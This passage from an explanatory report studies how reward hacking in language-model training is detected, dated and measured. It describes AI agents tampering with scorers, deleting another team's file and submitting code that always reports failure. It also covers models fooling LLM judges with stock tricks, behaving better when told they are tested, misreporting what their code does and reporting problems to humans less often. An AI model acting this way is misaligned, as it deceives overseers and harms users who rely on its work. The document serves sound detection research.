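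| Incorrect answer | 128 | 12 |
| No answer in the required form | 32 | 285 |

Comparing the outputs with an answer key therefore exposed the collapse without anyone reading them. The last row shows that the model had mostly stopped giving answers. Of the 35 it still gave, 66% were correct, compared with 56% before training, but that sample is too small to show that its legal reasoning had survived.

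Not every independent metric would have revealed that the model had stopped answering. During training, Sahoo and Shenk also logged a score that gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one and 0 for none. On the held-out questions, this score would have fallen only from 0.10 to 0.03, because a model that stops answering loses its correct answers but also avoids the penalty for incorrect ones. In the training log, the score stayed near zero, so someone watching it would have seen only that the model wasn't improving.

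In one printed example, the original model correctly answered a question about a contract clause with "Answer: Yes". The trained model instead wrote 203 words explaining the clause and never answered the question. Its output contained no citations and none of the jargon that the program counted, so its extra reward came from length alone.

Sahoo and Shenk call the behavior strategic abstention, but acknowledge a simpler explanation. The prompt required the answer at the end, and the program cut off every output at 256 tokens. Outputs averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so the model may have run out of room before answering rather than learned not to answer. The reward encouraged long outputs because it kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, more than would fit within the limit.

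Their proof shows why the model would abandon two-word answers, but not why it would leave the answer out of a long explanation. They prove that never answering earns at least as much as answering, provided that the texts are equally long and equally full of citations and jargon. Under those conditions, a long explanation that ends with an answer earns just as much as one without.

Running the trained model again with a higher limit would distinguish the two explanations. Reading the ends of the outputs could also help, since an output that stops mid-sentence has probably reached the limit, but the log printed only the first 500 characters of each output, so the endings are missing. The experiment also used only one random seed, so another run might have ended differently.

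A separate check on the citations was less useful than the answer key. It tested whether each citation had a plausible form, and all 12 case names it extracted from one set of outputs passed. Five were the same name, "Boxx v. Long". A reader could notice the repetition but would need a database of court cases to check whether the case exists.

### Cheating rates in the newest models

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often agents built on 20 models cheat during ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing boundaries, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up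 shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

The table shows some of Gray Swan's results. The figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's report on the tracker, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
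| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating is therefore rare in some current models and routine in others, at least in these scenarios. A low average can hide a weakness, because a model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%.

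Some models may also behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a sentence telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, so it doesn't show how much knowing about a test affects Gray Swan's figures.

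Peralice had also skimmed runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, and at first suspected the grader was wrong because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the grader was right. The model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference materially changed what its solutions did.

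## Why do averages hide exploits, and how many samples must be read to find them?

An average score combines outputs that contain an exploit with outputs that don't, just as a pass rate combines real solutions with gamed ones. If the exploit affects a share p of outputs, then:

mean change = (1 − p) · (change on ordinary outputs) + p · (change on exploited outputs)

In a hypothetical example, training improves ordinary outputs by 0.2 quality points, but an exploit appears on 4% of prompts and lowers quality by 2 points on each. Average quality still rises by 0.96 × 0.2 − 0.04 × 2, or 0.112 points, even though one answer in 25 has become much worse. The average would fall only if the exploit appeared on more than about 9% of prompts.

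Win rates can hide exploits too. If the new policy wins 55% of comparisons on ordinary prompts and 10% on the 4% of prompts where it uses an exploit, its overall win rate is 53.2%. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the 1.8 points lost to the exploit are hard to distinguish from noise. About 3,100 comparisons would make the loss twice the standard error, but the team would still need to know that the win rate would have been 55% without the exploit.

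Counting the 40 affected prompts separately would expose the exploit in the same 1,000 comparisons, because the policy would win about 4 of those 40 instead of 22.

### Cancellation, dilution and blind scores

In this example, gains elsewhere cancel the loss. An average can also hide an exploit confined to a few tasks, because the unaffected tasks dilute it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent AI evaluator METR, gives an extreme case. METR found that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, but eventually cheated in every run on one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems.

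Sometimes the score doesn't measure the fault. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in teams of up to nine copies of itself and rewarded each team for its results. Average performance on 16 benchmarks kept out of training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. In separate safety tests, the agents continued to refuse harmful actions, but in two of three scenarios they became less likely to report problems to humans. The reward did not depend on such reports, which the researchers suspect caused the decline, though they did not test this.

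A judge may even reward faults such as padding and flattery. Wahi describes a revised prompt that imitated an LLM judge's preferred vocabulary and raised the judge's pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

Only cancellation and dilution are effects of averaging. Breaking scores down by task can reveal them, but it doesn't help if the score ignores or rewards the fault, because each task's score then does the same. It also works only if the exploit is more common in some tasks than in others. If the 40 affected prompts were spread evenly over 20 tasks with 50 prompts each, every task's win rate would fall by 1.8 points, with a standard error of about 7 points. A team would then have to compare individual prompts.

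### Following each prompt between checkpoints

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) made this kind of comparison for small models about the size of GPT-2. The data include 61 rows of average scores for checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Abahana also matched answers to the same 64 prompts across 30 pairs of successive checkpoints, giving 1,920 transitions from one answer to the next. Two LLM judges rated the answers' helpfulness from 1 to 10. A transition counted as reward hacking if the proxy reward rose while the first judge's rating fell.

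Abahana trained most of the models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In some runs, Abahana subtracted an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty from the reward. The comparison also included supervised training on example answers and direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

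| Training method | Transitions | Reward rose, judge's rating fell |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no KL penalty | 256 | 14.5% |
| PPO, no KL penalty, small uncertainty penalty | 256 | 11.3% |
| PPO, no KL penalty, large uncertainty penalty | 256 | 10.9% |
| PPO, β = 0.001 | 256 | 7.4% |
| PPO, β = 0.005 | 128 | 0.8% |
| PPO, β = 0.01 | 128 | 0.8% |
| PPO, β = 0.03 | 128 | 9.4% |
| DPO and supervised training | 512 | 0% |

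Results for individual prompts revealed declines that gains on other prompts had offset in the averages. In one run with β = 0.001, the average reward and the average rating both improved between steps 200 and 500, but on 9 of the 64 prompts the reward rose while the rating fell. In 3 of 12 settings, reward hacking appeared on individual prompts but never in the averages, though one of those settings had only one such prompt.

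Some of the flagged answers had clearly become worse. When asked about tax software, one model first named H&R Block and TurboTax, which are real products. At the next checkpoint it recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The proxy reward rose, but the two judges' ratings fell from 6 to 2 and from 7 to 4.

The rates themselves are weaker evidence of exploits. In the runs with no penalty of either kind, both scores changed in 120 transitions. If the changes had been unrelated, the reward would have risen and the rating fallen in about 34 of them; the actual number was 37. This suggests that the reward model's scores were only weakly related to the judge's ratings of individual answers, which is a problem in itself, but it doesn't show that the policy had learned a particular exploit. Each judge also rated each answer only once, so some changes may be noise. When Abahana ignored changes smaller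 than 0.2, flagged transitions fell from 127 to 86.

Of the 64 prompts, 38 had at least two flagged transitions, about as many as would be expected if the 127 transitions were scattered at random. This count doesn't support Abahana's further conclusion that failures were concentrated on certain prompts.

Neither score changed in 418 of the 512 transitions for DPO and supervised training, and only one changed in the rest, so their 0% rate doesn't show that these methods resist exploits. The benefit of the uncertainty penalty is also unclear, since the confidence intervals for both reductions include zero.

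A table like this is therefore most useful for choosing which answers to read. It can direct a reader to the tax answer, which the average would have hidden, but someone still has to read that answer to tell a real decline from a noisy rating.

### How many random samples to read

If a team has no such list, it can read outputs at random. The chance that n random outputs include at least one example of an exploit with prevalence p is:

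chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Reading 50 outputs gives an 87% chance of seeing the exploit that occurs on 4% of prompts at least once. Finding rarer exploits requires reading many more. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of trajectories throughout training for two models, and the audit of *Occamy-1.0* confirmed four exploits in 4,352 trajectories.

| Prevalence | Where the figure comes from | Chance of an example in 50 reads | Reads needed for a 95% chance |
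|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Invented example | 87% | 74 |
| 2% | Upper limit in *MiMo-V2.6* | 64% | 149 |
| 0.7% | o3 on HCAST | 30% | 427 |
| 0.09% | *Occamy-1.0* audit | 4.5% | About 3,300 |

One example may not be enough to recognize an exploit, since some, like the template in the overoptimized summaries of 2020, become obvious only when someone reads several outputs together. If an exploit appears in 4% of outputs, a reader of 50 samples has only a 32% chance of seeing it at least three times. Raising that chance to 95% requires reading 156 samples.

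Readers also miss some exploits in the samples they read. If a reader recognizes an exploit only half the time, one that appears in 4% of samples is as hard to find as an always-recognized one that appears in 2%, and the chance of noticing it in 50 reads falls from 87% to 64%.

When a reader finds nothing, the same formula gives an upper limit on prevalence. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 300 random outputs contain no exploit, its prevalence is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask first how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects, and the same caution applies to reading samples.

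*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. In that case, n is the number of people in the subgroup. If the 300 outputs came from 30 tasks, with 10 from each, the limit for any single task would be about 26% (calculated with the exact formula, because 3/n is inaccurate for such small samples). A clean sample can therefore rule out an exploit that is common overall but miss one that affects a quarter of the outputs on a particular task.

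How rare an exploit can be and still matter depends on how training changes its frequency. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with an LLM judge as the only reward source. They first taught the model 14 ways to fool such judges, including answering with a single brace or the words "Thought process:". Before reinforcement learning, they sampled 4,000 answers for each combination of starting model and problem difficulty, and used a program to detect the tricks. By the rule of three, a trick absent from all 4,000 has a prevalence below 0.075%.

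To predict which trick would take hold first, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the model used each trick by how often the judge accepted it. The trick with the highest product took hold first in all 12 main runs in which any did. In one later run, a false claim of authority took hold before a trick that the judge accepted more often. The model used the false claim in 2.1% of its answers, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. The judge accepted the other trick 90% of the time, but it appeared in only 0.6% of answers.

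In the main runs, a trick took hold only if accepted uses of it made up at least 0.75% of the model's answers at the start. Reading about 400 random answers would give a 95% chance of seeing a trick that common. But in *Steering RL Training*, cheating took over from a starting rate of only 0.09%.

Training can amplify an exploit too rare for a reader to find, because training processes far more outputs than a reader does. Deng and colleagues found that generating more answers per prompt can make exploits dominate sooner, and suggest that this is because a rare exploit is then more likely to appear and be reinforced. If each answer to a prompt has a 0.09% chance of containing the exploit, the chance that at least one answer contains it is 1.4% with 16 answers and 5.6% with 64.

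### Reading the highest-scoring outputs

Reading the highest-scoring outputs first can greatly reduce the number you need to read to find an exploit. Suppose an exploit appears in 4% of outputs, and half of those outputs score in the top 5%. Exploits make up 0.04 × 0.5 / 0.05, or 40%, of that top group. Reading six outputs from the group gives a 95% chance of finding one, compared with 74 random reads from all outputs. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* likewise tracks how common a planted exploit is among high-scoring outputs, although that share can be much higher than the overall prevalence.

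Zarov and colleagues used this approach while training their teams of agents in 147 environments, each with its own tasks and grader. Every one to three days, they reconstructed the submissions from the three best sessions in each environment and checked what they did. In one environment, agents had to write a graphics driver, and 93% of the visible compiler tests passed when the compiler reported failure. Drivers that always reported failure earned about 80% of their reward that way. The three best sessions scored between 0.71 and 0.76, while the best honest driver scored 0.37.

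The team also found exploits with middling scores. In another environment, agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a compact format for programs. Printing "error" for every input scored 28.74, about three quarters of the best honest result, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. Someone who read only the highest-scoring sessions would probably have missed this exploit, but reading 12 random sessions would have given them a better than 95% chance of finding it. Zarov and colleagues also look for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually means the agents gave the same answer for every input.

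Reading only high-scoring runs also misses exploits that failed. METR first read unusually high-scoring runs on RE-Bench, then read every o3 run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating. The second search found far more cases because many attempts to cheat had failed. On HCAST, no score can exceed 1 and many tasks are pass or fail, so an exploit doesn't stand out from an honest success. METR used another model to flag suspicious HCAST runs before people reviewed them.

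METR compared a monitoring model with a high-score search on RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found two cases of cheating. The monitor alone found two others, and the search alone found one other. If the methods' misses were independent, the estimated total would be 3 × 4 / 2, or six cases, one of which neither method found. Five cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show that neither method was enough on its own.

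Filtering during training also changes which samples score highest. In *MiMo-V2.6*, an automatic grader sets the reward of confirmed exploits to zero, so sorting by final reward puts them at the bottom. Any exploits still at the top are ones the grader missed, so the top-scoring outputs are worth reading to check the grader.

### Combining three kinds of sample

A team doesn't know in advance whether an exploit scores highly, is widespread or is confined to one task, so it should divide its reading among top-scoring outputs, random outputs and outputs from every task. The table compares three ways to allocate 200 reads across 100 tasks of equal size. The mixed sample consists of 50 outputs from the top 5% of scores, 50 random outputs and one output from each task. The exploits are hypothetical, and the percentages assume that readers recognize every exploit they read.

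| Exploit | 200 top-scoring | 200 random | Mixed sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 0.4% of outputs, half of them in the top 5% of scores | Over 99% | 55% | 93% |
| In 4% of outputs, never in the top 5% of scores | 0% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| In every output for one task, never in the top 5% of scores | 0% | 87% | 100% |

The mixed sample is slightly less likely than the best choice to find the high-scoring exploit, but it has at least a 93% chance of finding each of the three. Reading only the top-scoring samples would miss two of them completely, and reading only random samples would miss the high-scoring one almost half the time.

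Reading every task is also useful because an exploit on one task can spread to others. Deng and colleagues fitted a statistical model to records of training runs to estimate how strongly rewarding an exploit on one prompt encouraged exploits on other prompts. The grid-coloring and prime-factor problems ranked highest. These estimates suggest that a task can matter more than its share of all exploits indicates.

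To estimate how common exploits are, the team should leave out the 50 top-scoring outputs, since it chose them for their scores. If none of the other 150 contains an exploit, probably fewer than 2% of all outputs do.

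## Does reading training logs date an exploit better than watching the score?

A team that finds an exploit in a trained model needs to know when it began to choose which checkpoint to go back to. *MiMo-V2.6* reports auditing agents' trajectories throughout training because a changing policy can discover shortcuts that screening before training did not find.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* provides the most direct evidence on dating exploits. The researchers planted the exploits, so they knew when each one began. An AI agent that read the training logs dated five of the six exploits to within 16 steps and the sixth to within 82. But the agent could also see the score, and the researchers tested no detector that used the score alone. The experiment therefore shows that reading logs can date an exploit, but not that it does so better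 than watching the score.

### Planting an exploit

The researchers call their setup CHERRL, for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL. Two LLM judges, both based on the model Qwen3.5-27B, examine every answer. The clean judge scores it from 0 to 1 against a rubric, and the biased judge only checks whether it contains one chosen habit. The training reward combines them:

proxy reward = clean score + α · bonus

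The bonus is 1 if the answer contains the habit and 0 if it doesn't. In the main runs α was 0.5, so a mediocre answer with the habit could earn as much as a perfect answer without it. The clean score is the gold reward, although it is also part of what the policy optimizes. When two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand, their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average.

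The researchers planted four habits:

- *Lexical*: particular wording, such as "empower" in one dataset and a "feel free" closing in the other.
- *Tone*: a blessing, or a polite or reassuring closing.
- *Self-praise*: a statement that the answer is good or does what the user asked.
- *Format*: a rigid three-part structure.

The experiments trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, HealthBench (medical conversations) and VerInstruct (instructions with constraints that a grader can check). Six of the eight combinations of habit and dataset produced reward hacking. The policy did not adopt the tone habit on VerInstruct or the format habit on HealthBench, probably because those habits were too rare there to discover in the time available.

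### How the researchers defined onset

At each training step, the researchers calculated two numbers. The first is the average gap between the proxy reward and the clean score. The clean score cancels out, so the gap is 0.5 times the share of answers that earned the bonus. A gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers earned it. The second is how common the habit was among answers with a proxy reward of at least 0.99, which a program measured by matching text patterns.

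The researchers smoothed the gap and the prevalence over five steps and took the onset to be the first step at which both passed their thresholds. Any single threshold would be arbitrary, so they tried three for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the prevalence (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). They used the most common of the 12 resulting dates as the reference onset, and the range of dates shows how much the onset depends on the thresholds.

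| Dataset and habit | Reference onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

Neither number measures whether the answers got worse, so these dates show when a habit spread, not when quality began to fall. The format habit has the widest range because it spread gradually. The "feel free" closing spread much faster. Its prevalence passed 20% at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111.

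### Why some habits began earlier

The odds ratio in the last column measures whether a habit was more or less common in good answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploit had begun. The researchers counted an answer as good if its clean score was above 0.5. They divided the odds of finding the habit in a good answer by the odds of finding it in any other answer, so a ratio above 1 means the habit was more common in good answers. With a ratio of 0.53, a habit that appeared in 10% of the other answers would appear in about 5.6% of good ones.

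Habits with higher ratios generally began earlier. This makes sense because a policy learning to give better answers also picks up the habits that tend to come with them, and the bonus then reinforces those habits. Self-praise, which accompanied poor answers, took more than 450 steps to begin on both datasets.

But six runs are few, and the researchers' additional tests weaken the pattern. They repeated two of the settings with α at 0.3 and 1.0, and calculated each odds ratio over the first 30 steps as well as the first 60. In five of the six comparisons, the format habit on VerInstruct had a higher ratio than the lexical habit on HealthBench, yet it always began much later. The datasets differ, and the format habit was also harder to produce. When asked directly for each habit, Qwen3-4B produced the format habit in 66% of attempts and each of the others in at least 95%.

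Raising the bonus size α from 0.3 to 1.0 also moved the onset of the lexical habit from step 133 to step 70 and the onset of the format habit from step 316 to step 262. However, the format habit's smoothed prevalence reached 30% at step 311 or 312 whatever the bonus, so some of the differences between onsets may come from how onset is defined rather than from the policy's behavior.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a separate experiment with planted errors, found that the reliability of a checker's error also affects whether a policy exploits it. The policy learned to use a certain trigger when the checker always accepted wrong answers containing it, but not when the checker accepted them only half the time. The odds ratio does not account for this reliability, which also helped predict which trick took hold first in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues.

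Chance also affects the date. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs and found that the onset, defined as the first step at which half of the answers contain an exploit, varied considerably between repeated runs of the same recipe. Using the median of five runs to predict the median of five others gave an average error of 23.5%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists CHERRL among the results that rest on a single random seed or a single pairing of policy and judge. The difference between onsets at steps 91 and 116 may therefore mean little, but the difference between steps 91 and 460 is harder to attribute to chance.

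### What benchmarks recorded

The researchers also tested the trained models on IFBench, which measures how strictly a model follows instructions, and Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge to compare answers to difficult general prompts.

| Reward used in training | IFBench, after VerInstruct | Arena-Hard, after VerInstruct | HealthBench score, after HealthBench | Arena-Hard, after HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
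| None (original model) | 31.7 | 10.3 | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 8.5 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| With lexical bonus | 27.3 | 9.5 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| With self-praise bonus | 23.7 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 8.5 |
| With format bonus | 27.3 | 7.0 | No exploit | No exploit |
| With tone bonus | No exploit | No exploit | 43.2 | 10.7 |

After training on VerInstruct, the self-praising model beat the cleanly trained one on Arena-Hard, 10.5 to 8.5, even though it scored almost ten points lower on IFBench. The researchers suspect that such habits misled Arena-Hard's judge. They may be right, but self-praise lowered the Arena-Hard score after training on HealthBench. A score near 10% on 500 prompts also has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so either Arena-Hard difference could be noise. It is safer to conclude that a large loss on IFBench did not show up on Arena-Hard.

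The benchmarks closest to the training task were more informative. All three exploited models trained on VerInstruct scored lower on IFBench than the original model, a drop that would have alerted a team without anyone reading an answer. On HealthBench, only the self-praising model fell below the original. The models with the lexical and tone habits improved slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2. Their shortfall is visible only by comparison with the clean run, which scored 47.4, and a team training a real product has no clean run.

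### What the detectors found

The researchers then gave several detectors the logs of the six exploited runs and asked them to find when each exploit began. Each log entry contained the training step, prompt, rubric, answer and proxy reward. It did not contain the clean score, the bonus or any hint about which habit to look for.

The paper's own detector, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, is a language model that chooses which steps to read, runs calculations and tracks its hypotheses. The paper compares it with Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic that was given the same logs, and with a fixed monitor. The monitor read three answers, along with the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. All three detectors used Qwen3.5-plus. The table shows each detector's error relative to the reference onset.

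| Exploit | Detection agent | Claude Code | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 7 steps late | 23 late | Missed |
| HealthBench, lexical | 5 early | 5 late | Missed |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 16 late | 104 late | 53 late |
| VerInstruct, format | 82 late | 40 late | 18 early |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 6 early | 14 late | Missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 4 late | 12 late | 146 early |

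The detection agent found all six exploits. Its largest dating error, for the format habit, was still within that exploit's wide range. Claude Code also found all six, so a general agent was enough to discover that something was wrong, but it dated most exploits less accurately than the detection agent did. The fixed monitor missed three exploits, and giving it the score as well did not help.

The researchers attribute the monitor's failures to reading each step in isolation. "Feel free to ask more questions" is a normal way to end a medical answer, and it looks suspicious only to someone who knows it was rare at step 50 and common at step 120. The monitor also read very little. If a habit appears in 20% of answers, a sample of three has only a 49% chance of including it. In a 500-step run, 16 evenly spaced steps are about 33 steps apart, so the "feel free" closing could have risen from 20%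 to 60% between two of them. The agent could read more, choose where to read and run its own calculations, so comparing steps explains only part of its advantage.

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested comparison more directly. They built 517 transcripts of coding agents, 249 of them without an exploit, and had software engineers check them. GPT-5.2, the best model they tested, had an F1 score of 45% when it judged each transcript alone and 63% when it saw several together. F1 penalizes both missed exploits and false alarms. Models did better when more of the transcripts in a group had no exploit, presumably because these showed normal behavior. Models still had more trouble with exploits that depended on the meaning of the code than with those visible in its form. The transcripts were synthetic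 and did not come from successive stages of training, but the results support the view that comparison helps.

The detection agent could date an exploit accurately and still misidentify it. When run on another model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, it dated self-praise on HealthBench to within one step but labeled it a formatting template. Claude Code, using Anthropic's Haiku model, dated the same exploit 302 steps too early and attributed it to longer answers. That counts as an error because the reference covers only the planted habit, but the answers may have been getting longer at that point.

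The evaluation also left out the two runs in which no exploit developed. Those runs could have shown how often each detector raises a false alarm, which a team would need to know before stopping a run because a detector flagged it.

### How the agent searched

The researchers examined the records of three successful searches and found the same sequence in each. In the search for the "feel free" closing, it went as follows:

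1. The agent sampled answers from early, middle and late in training.
2. It noticed the closing and made it a candidate.
3. It measured how common the closing was at several steps, to find one step before the rise and one after it.
4. It read the steps between them more closely.
5. It reported step 91, the exact reference onset, with evidence from before, during and after the rise.

In another run, the agent discovered the word "empower" by itself, then found that it was increasingly associated with high scores. Self-praise has no single telltale word, so for that exploit the agent relied more on reading high-scoring answers.

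In a fourth search, with a different Qwen model, the agent found the exploit but dated it far too late. It mainly compared the first checkpoint with the last, correctly saw that "empower" had become common, and reported the final step, 631, as the onset, when the reference onset was step 116. Limiting the number of tool calls often had a similar effect, because the agent didn't look at enough intermediate steps. Allowing more calls generally helped, but not in every run.

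The researchers recommend a similar procedure for human auditors. An auditor should find a candidate habit, measure how common it is at a few widely spaced checkpoints, find where it rises, and then read closely around that point. Reading only the latest high-scoring answers is not enough. A convincing report should show that the habit was rare before the onset, rose sharply, and continued to earn reward afterward.

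This procedure is sensible, but the researchers did not test people on it. Five of them could agree on whether an answer showed a habit, but only after being told which habit to look for. Finding a candidate habit is harder, and only AI agents attempted it. Even the agents were looking specifically for reward hacking, and the detection agent had tools for checking common types. Most of the planted habits also leave visible traces, such as a repeated phrase or a fixed layout. A policy that gradually learned to make false claims sound more plausible would be harder to date because there would be no phrase to count.

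### Dating an exploit from numbers alone

A detector that used only the score might have dated the exploit reasonably well in some CHERRL runs. The "feel free" closing rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. If the share of all answers earning the bonus rose as much, the average reward would rise by about 0.2, which could visibly bend the curve. The format habit spread too slowly to produce such a clear bend. A real improvement could also bend the curve this way, so someone would still have to read the answers to find the cause.

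In other cases, the training reward can't be used to date the exploit at all. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong LLM judge, and checked the answers with a panel of three stronger models. The training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint in all four main runs. With the weak judge, the panel's score had already peaked and begun to decline by then. On HealthBench, which neither the training judge nor the panel had scored, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

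Another number did find the turning point. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the policy the rubric, had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and then calculated how probable those same answers would be if it had not seen the rubric:

gap = average log probability per token without the rubric − average log probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative and moves toward zero as the policy learns to answer as if it could see the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped improving partway through training. In every run, the gap's best value came within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. This method needs neither a reader nor a second judge, but it dates when useful learning stopped, not when a habit first appeared.

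The gap can also miss a problem that the rubric doesn't cover. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap, the training reward and the panel's rubric score all improved until near the end. But when the panel compared answers without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, so the policy could raise its score by adding material, and none of the three rubric-based measures showed when to stop.

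## How reliable are reviewers' judgments?

Researchers have often measured how well people choose the better of two outputs, and sometimes how well they recognize an exploit already described to them. They have hardly ever measured how well people find exploits that nobody has described, although finding them is the main purpose of sample inspection. A reader who is good at one of these tasks may be bad at another.

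### Choosing the better output

Summaries and chat answers rarely have an answer key, so researchers usually measure how often two people make the same choice. Two people who guess will sometimes agree by luck, and they will agree more often when there are fewer options. A simple correction removes the luck:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows the corrected agreement for OpenAI's two summarization projects. Chance agreement is 25% for Ziegler and colleagues, who asked people to pick the best of four texts, and 50% for Stiennon and colleagues, who asked for the better of two.

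| Project and pair of judges | Observed agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, two researchers | about 60% | 0.47 |
| 2019, researcher and labeler, positive story continuations | 38% | 0.17 |
| 2019, researcher and labeler, Reddit summaries | 46% | 0.28 |
| 2020, two researchers | 73% | 0.46 |
| 2020, researcher and labeler | 77% | 0.54 |

After the correction, the researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both projects. The labelers' agreement with them on Reddit summaries nearly doubled.

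The 2019 labelers worked for an outside company, Scale AI, and the researchers gave it written instructions and about 100 examples. In 2020 the researchers trained the labelers themselves, held office hours, discussed disagreements in video calls and dismissed the weakest performers. They made all these changes at once, so nobody can tell which helped most. The researchers also excluded comparisons in which either person had no preference, which probably raised the 2020 figures.

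Agreement depended heavily on the comparison. It was about 85% when the best labelers compared a human-written summary with a varied sample from the imitation model, and about 65% when the least proficient labelers compared two varied samples from one trained policy.

High agreement between judges also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Two judges who are each right 84% of the time and make unrelated mistakes will agree on about 73% of two-way choices. Two judges with the same bias can agree far more often and both be wrong, as the 2019 labelers may have been when they favored copied sentences.

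### Recognizing an exploit from a description

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports an unusually careful test of whether people can recognize a known habit in a model's answers. Five of the researchers independently rated the same 120 answers from four CHERRL runs in which they had planted such habits. They took ten answers from each run before the exploit's onset, ten around it and ten after it, then shuffled them and hid the training step and reward. After practicing on separate examples, each person rated the habit as absent, weak or dominant.

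The five raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α, was 0.897, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The statistic works for any number of raters, and the version used here counts a disagreement between "absent" and "dominant" as worse than one between neighboring levels. All five raters gave the same rating to 85 of the 120 answers (70.8%). On 34 of the other 35, their ratings differed by only one level.

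However, the raters knew which habit to look for, unlike someone inspecting a real training run. They had also helped write the paper, and two thirds of the answers came from periods when the habit was probably either rare or obvious. The result shows that people can reliably confirm a visible habit they already suspect, but not that they would have suspected it on their own.

People agree much less when they have to check a text's meaning to recognize a fault. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), paid annotators who had passed a qualification test looked for factual errors in summaries. Their agreement (α) was 0.53 on whether a summary contained any factual error and 0.19 on intrinsic errors, which misrepresent something in the source.

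Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, 2023) found a similar contrast using a different chance-corrected measure of agreement, Gwet's AC1. Crowdworkers' agreement was 0.94 on whether a model had refused a request and 0.64 on whether its answer contained a factual error.

Classifying an exploit can also be harder than spotting one. For *hacktrace* (2026), an outside annotator labeled 305 coding transcripts without seeing an AI judge's labels. The annotator and the judge chose the same category 78.5% of the time. Most disagreements were between similar categories, such as bypassing an evaluation and tampering with its tests. The annotator used a language model to help interpret the code, so the comparison did not test a person working alone.

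### AI detectors and the labels behind their scores

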